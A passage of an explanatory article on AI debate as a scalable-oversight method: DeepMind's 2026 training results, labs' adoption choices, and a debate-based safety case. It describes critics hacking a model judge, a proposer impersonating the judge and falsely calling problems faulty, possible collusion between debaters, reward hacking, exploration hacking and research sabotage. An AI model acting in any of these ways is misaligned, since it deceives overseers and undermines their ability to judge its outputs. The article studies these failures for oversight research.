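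The proposer's answers improved during training, and more than they did without a critic. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every answer in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In a longer version of the game, the critic agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

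This is judge hacking by the critic. The proposer could still improve because right answers still earned more than wrong ones, but the arrangement isn't safe. A critic that kept getting better at hacking the judge would eventually win every time, and the proposer would have nothing left to learn from.

The gain was also tentative. The published curves came from a single training run of each kind, and with a stronger judge, training with a critic looked much the same as training without one. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the team limited how long it could reason, which artificially created room for improvement.

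### DeepMind's training runs

In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues wanted to test debate with a proposer that still had a lot to learn. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to play both proposer and critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems by itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

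After each exchange, the judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was right. If six votes were in favour, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not learn during training and never saw the correct answers.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the proposer. In the baseline, the same judge rated the answers without any critic. In the other, a program compared each answer with the correct one, which shows roughly how much better the model could have become with perfect rewards. The three methods reached these peak accuracies on new problems:

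| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The percentage is less certain than it looks because the researchers trained on correct answers only once. If another such run had peaked one point lower or higher, debate would have closed about 57% or 37% of the gap. The two-point gain itself is better supported, with three runs of the baseline and four of debate. But most of the improvement since the start of training had come without a critic.

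After accuracy peaked in the baseline, the judge's ratings kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. A lab working on problems without known answers would see only the ratings, so it could not tell when to stop training. Avoiding this decline could matter more to such a lab than two points of accuracy.

The proposer's behavior explains some of the decline. Without a critic, it learned to add comments to its solutions written as if they came from the judge. It did this in about 90% of solutions after 30% of the training, and in nearly all after 60%. It also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge, though it still skipped steps and sometimes claimed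 the problem was faulty.

The training also overcame an instruction to cheat. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to overcome than a goal the model has learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides try to win, because two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

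### Why the critic needed a word limit

All of these gains depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words on what the critic could show the judge, though the critic could reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

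Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training probably produces judge hacking by default. Instructions did not prevent it. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward for attacking them. It ended up behaving just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the proposer. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer.

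Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt to the proposer's answer, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. They accept this in principle, and accept that the critic may lie, if the proposer's answers get better. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. But they are uncomfortable with the 150-word limit, since a subtle mistake may take longer to explain. The limit protects the judge from empty attacks, but it may also keep out the objections that a weak judge most needs.

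In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore recognise many mistakes but had trouble persuading the judge, which may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

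Rebuttals helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words, which made it easier to hack even with a critic present. Letting the proposer answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. The critic invented quotations from the solution and the proposer replied with accusations in capital letters, but the rebuttal still exposed enough of the bluffing for the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics.

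Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict, probably because their critics could agree with a good answer and had no incentive to bluff. Rebuttals are more useful against an opponent that has learned to make things up.

The DeepMind team also disagrees with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. A long training run gives the proposer time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while choosing among 50 solutions does not. However, Kenton and colleagues published no figures for their preliminary experiments, and a fair comparison would use the same model as a fixed critic and as a learning one, with the same problems and judge.

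The evidence that debate training can work thus comes mainly from one team, one set of problems and one pair of models. The small prover-estimator experiment, in which neither player clearly improved, does not contradict this result, because it used weaker models and a more complicated game. The proposer also learned more slowly in debate than in the baseline, partly because half of each training batch went to the critic.

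### What carries over to human judges

None of the 2026 training experiments used human judges, and the DeepMind team does not plan for people to judge individual debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of models to judge the training of the next, while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the game. Using models as judges saves a lot of human time. The experiment with the Qwen models used 512 debates for each training step, so a run of 100 steps needed 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, people would need more than 4,200 hours to judge the run.

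Using models as judges also changes the question OpenAI tried to answer with its physics debates. If people no longer decide the debates, it matters less whether a layperson can follow an expert and more whether the judging model decides as careful people would. The fixed judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* learned from human verdicts, which is one way to connect a model's decisions to people's. A trained debater can still look for cases where such a judge differs from the people it learned from.

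Some of the tactics in these experiments would probably fail with people. Few human judges would accept a solution because it contained a note saying the judge was convinced. But a confident calculation with a wrong number in it might persuade them, especially if they couldn't redo it. In Liu's trial, selected rhetoric moved human verdicts too, even though the debaters had no training. The experiments with models therefore show that optimisation finds a judge's weaknesses quickly, but not which weaknesses it would find in people or how much damage they would do.

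The capability floor is also hard to apply to people. A careful person can usually check a counterexample to a short program, so people may be above the floor for many programming problems. But on the physics questions, OpenAI's judges were attentive and still could not tell which expert had made the mistake. Whether people are good enough judges probably depends on the kind of objection a critic can raise in each subject, so a general test of their ability would not be enough to tell.

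Nearly all these results also come from problems whose answers a program or an answer key can check. Researchers need such problems to measure whether training works, but labs can already train on them without debate. Kenton and colleagues expect that a persuasive bad argument will be harder to tell from a good one when the question involves values or has no agreed answer. For those tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a stronger model that takes no part in the training. Such a model could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it would miss any mistake they both make.

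## Did the results drive the labs' choices?

Google DeepMind's debate training was research, and no AI lab appears to have said that it trained a released model with debate. No lab appears to have given OpenAI's or Ought's human experiments as its reason for leaving out debate or factored cognition, either.

This does not prove that labs never used debate. They disclose little about the rewards they train on, and research can stay private for a long time. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported that DeepMind's oversight team had put most of its effort into debate experiments, which it had not yet published. The paper on debate training came out a month later. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a similar project, outsiders might not know.

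### OpenAI

Debate started at OpenAI, where Irving hired Barnes, who later ran the physics debates. In the April talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) listed Reflection, which he led, among the company's teams.

By 2022 the emphasis had changed. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that it wanted to use debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, but that its main direction was based on recursive reward modelling. In this method, models trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next models on tasks such as finding all the flaws in a large body of code. Jan Leike had worked on human feedback and recursive reward modelling at DeepMind for four years before he joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

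In 2023 Leike became co-leader of Superalignment, a new OpenAI team that gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Leike resigned. Daily Maverick (2024) quoted him saying that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Some interest in the wider field of scalable oversight remained at OpenAI. In the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown presented the views of his colleague Stephen McAleer, who thought alignment needed methods that scale with the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and included scalable oversight among the candidates. Debate had gone from a central project to one option among several, but OpenAI had not publicly rejected it.

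### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who helped propose debate, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amanda Askell also moved there. The debate agenda that Anthropic developed with New York University is the clearest evidence of how the early trials affected a lab's plans.

The agenda kept the competition between two debaters but dropped the tree of subclaims. The judge reads the whole debate and trains extensively on questions with known answers. Bowman proposed letting judges leave a debate undecided, and Anthropic explained that this was meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. The researchers accepted that some questions would then take enormous resources to settle and that others might become impossible to settle.

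Anthropic took Barnes and Christiano's findings into account by narrowing debate instead of dropping it. After the experiments with Claude 2, the researchers thought the protocol was promising enough to keep studying. They wanted to try more kinds of tasks, use human judges, and test whether debate still works when the models are already scheming against their overseers. These research plans do not show that debate played any part in training the Claude models that customers used.

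### Google DeepMind

DeepMind has the longest continuous record. Irving led its Scalable Alignment Team after leaving OpenAI, and research on debate continued after he moved to the British government. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called amplified oversight (their term for scalable oversight) one of their team's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half.

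Shah and colleagues were also disappointed by the team's 2024 experiments with prompted debates. Debate brought no clear gain when judges could see all the information. When the debate was about a text hidden from the judge, it did much worse than showing the judge the text, although theory suggested it should do about as well. The experiments also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, an effect Shah and colleagues considered essential in the long run.

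The team attributed the negative results to the judges. The arguments looked good, but the judge models were poor at assessing them. The team therefore planned a different experiment, in which it would first train the judges to resemble human ones and then train the debaters.

In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still expressed more hope for debate than for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and developers rely on it to generalise correctly. It based this comparison on debate's theoretical properties, not on trials with people.

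DeepMind's case for using models as judges begins with tasks that a program can't fully check, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fuzzy tasks. For example, a coding agent should write code that people can maintain, but tests don't measure maintainability. If the agent gets a high reward for changing the tests, it may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see preventing such mistakes in supervision as the main benefit of debate. They suspect that, with strong enough training, a model will exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it.

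Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than the alternatives to keep working as models improve, because the model being trained also supplies the critic. One alternative is to keep updating the reward model.

None of this had visibly reached Gemini by July 2026. Shah and Farquhar wrote in an update that their team had long avoided work on Gemini's current priorities because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team had since changed its mind and wanted to get more of its work into production. It had already helped install probes, which read a model's internal activity, to protect against misuse, but the update describes debate only as research.

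### Why Irving, Christiano and Barnes moved on

At first glance, the researchers' own moves seem to suggest that the results influenced the labs' choices. Irving left OpenAI after the first physics debates. Christiano left at the end of January 2021, about a month after he and Barnes published their account of obfuscated arguments. By April, Barnes had stopped working on debate but was still at OpenAI.

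In *AMA*, an online question session that spring, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had always expected to return to it, and would probably have left sooner if he had not had to manage the alignment team after Irving's departure. Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had also left. He did not mention the debate trials. His explanation fits Wentworth's recollection that foundational research was Christiano's fallback if Ought's trials failed. Disappointment may therefore have contributed, but by his own account he would have left anyway.

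Barnes came closest to giving the results as a reason. She told AXRP that obfuscated arguments needed "a completely different approach" rather than changes to the rules, then discussed imitative generalisation, a technique intended to reach knowledge that debate cannot extract from a model. The trials seem to have changed the direction of her research, but she was not explaining a decision by OpenAI.

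Irving kept working on debate. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had not fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier, so they can hardly have been why he left OpenAI. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he moved from industry to government because coordination needed more work. He later left AISI for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to study scalable oversight, among other subjects.

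### Critics and model judges

The labs did adopt methods that resemble parts of debate. In 2022, OpenAI trained models to criticise their own answers, and people who read the critiques found 50% more flaws than people working without them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls this effect surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The result made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling.

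In 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was starting to give this kind of help to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT helps a rater in some of the ways an opponent helps a judge in debate, but it does not compete against the model that wrote the code.

Shah and Farquhar describe a study in which people checked facts in AI-written answers. Evidence found by a model helped them a lot, but adding the model's reasoning and confidence could make them trust the model too much and become less accurate.

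Using a model as the judge also removes the human rater. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers, then compares answers using written principles. Irving, one of debate's inventors, told 80,000 Hours that he believes labs have trained models on model judgements since OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that began the current line of reasoning systems, but that he was not certain because he had not worked at a lab in that period. His uncertainty suggests that public information is not enough to establish what labs train on.

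The table compares these methods with the 2018 proposal.

| Part of the 2018 proposal | Critiques for human raters | Model judge alone | DeepMind's debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model looks for flaws in the answer | Yes | Only the judge | Yes |
| The critic gains when the author loses | No | No critic | Yes |
| The author can reply | No | No | In some runs |
| A person decides | Yes | No | No |

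The simpler methods share the problem that stopped OpenAI's trials. Irving pointed out that obfuscated arguments threaten every form of scalable oversight, including amplification and constitutional AI, once people can no longer reliably supervise the models. A model that can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument can't find it as a critic or a judge either. Obfuscated arguments would therefore be a poor reason to replace debate with critics and model judges, although they could be a reason not to put extra effort into debate.

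### Other explanations

#### The cost of human judges

The cost of human judges probably didn't decide the labs' choices in 2020. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* says a model of GPT-3's size needs feedback from about 50,000 human comparisons to behave much better. Judging 50,000 debates would take about 8,300 hours at the ten minutes each that Barnes's team allowed. At the $30 an hour that OpenAI offered its debaters, that would cost $250,000, or $1.5 million if each debate took an hour. A large lab could afford either amount. Careful judges were harder to find, though, and the New York University trial took months.

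Human judging has become less practical since then. A single attempt at a task can now be millions of tokens long, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. This explains why labs want model judges, but not why they would use them without an opposing debater.

#### Models that could not argue

The weakness of early models explains more of the labs' choices than the trial results do. Anthropic and Bowman both reported that models could barely debate until about 2023, so debate would not have been usable for training before then, whatever the human trials had found.

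This explanation is weaker after 2024, because models could argue well enough to help judges in Khan's experiments. It may still apply to long debates. Irving said in 2026 that models' accuracy falls after a few exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. But DeepMind's training needed only one critique per answer, so labs did not have to wait for models that could debate at length.

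#### Cheaper feedback

Labs also had a cheaper method that seemed to work. Leike was impressed that so few comparisons had changed a model's behaviour so much. Irving recalls Amodei arguing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. If Irving remembers correctly, Amodei, who co-authored the debate proposal, already had a reason to rely on simpler training before most of the physics debates took place. OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* also favours incremental steps over "working backward from hypothetical end states". Debate's inventors had worked backward, starting from hypothetical AI systems that people could no longer check.

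There were warning signs that cheap feedback might not be enough. Irving described how, in about 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after the team also trained it on poetry. He also noted that released models still engage in reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its developers want, even though labs have tried hard to eliminate it. Despite these failures, labs could still have acted on the belief that cheap feedback was enough.

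#### Tasks with checkable answers

Labs could also avoid the problem by training models on mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the result. Brown-Cohen and Kenton credit such training with many of the most impressive abilities of current models. But it became prominent with o1 in 2024, so it can't explain why OpenAI had chosen a different main direction by 2022. It also doesn't cover the fuzzy parts of a task, for which labs need some kind of judge.

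#### Staff departures

The timing at OpenAI fits this explanation best. Irving and Christiano left, Leike arrived with experience in recursive reward modelling, and that method became the main direction. Later departures made a return to debate less likely. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained that August.

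Researchers' departures can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind continued its debate research after Irving left. Anthropic had Amodei and Askell, but their presence led to no publicly known use of debate in a released model.

#### The difficulty of changing a production system

A method that works in research can still be hard to fit into the training of a commercial model. In December 2025, Shah told the podcaster Wiblin that working out what safety work to do was easier than implementing it within a company's competing constraints. Even the probes in Gemini were complex to add because they affected many parts of Google's systems. Debate would change the training itself. DeepMind has not reported trying it in a production run, so there is no direct evidence of how hard that would be.

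Before 2023, models were weak and cheaper feedback was satisfactory, which is enough to explain why labs did not train with debate. The change of staff may also help explain why OpenAI chose recursive reward modelling in particular. The disappointing trials came at the same time, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the other factors without knowing what OpenAI discussed internally. The availability of tasks with checkable answers and the difficulty of changing production systems probably explain the labs' choices since 2024 better than the results of a few physics debates do.

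### What adoption would still require

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a lab would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

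The sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. One copy of the model advises developers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The company does not ask either copy questions that depend on value judgements.

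The lab would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share below a set limit.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The third and fourth claims restrict where a lab could use the model. Suppose one bad decision can cost at most *r*, and *k* decisions pass before retraining can correct the model. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned model, grows no faster than

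*r* × *k* × √*T*,

up to a constant factor. Four times as many decisions only double this bound, so the average loss per decision is halved. The bound is useful for research tasks in which single mistakes are cheap. It gives no protection if one decision could be catastrophic, because *r* is then enormous.

The first claim depends on the model exploring all its options during training. A model could deliberately avoid some winning strategies, such as a good counterargument it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and write that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to stop training the first debater, Alice, while continuing to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's rewards hardly fall, she was probably not avoiding winning strategies.

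The second claim holds only if obfuscated arguments cannot defeat the protocol and if human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reliably reward correct answers. The sketch relies on the prover-estimator protocol to meet the first condition, so it covers only questions with stable arguments. In DeepMind's later runs without a word limit, the critic's success no longer depended on being right, which showed how the second claim can fail.

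OpenAI's trials bear mainly on this second claim. Even if they had gone perfectly, a lab would still have had no answer to exploration hacking, which human debaters could not have revealed. Buhl and colleagues thought the techniques of 2025 were not enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety argument, though they expected further research to help.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for tending to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A lab that based its safety case on debate would have to do some of that planning, because the case's first two claims are about training, so the lab would have to choose debate before training the model.
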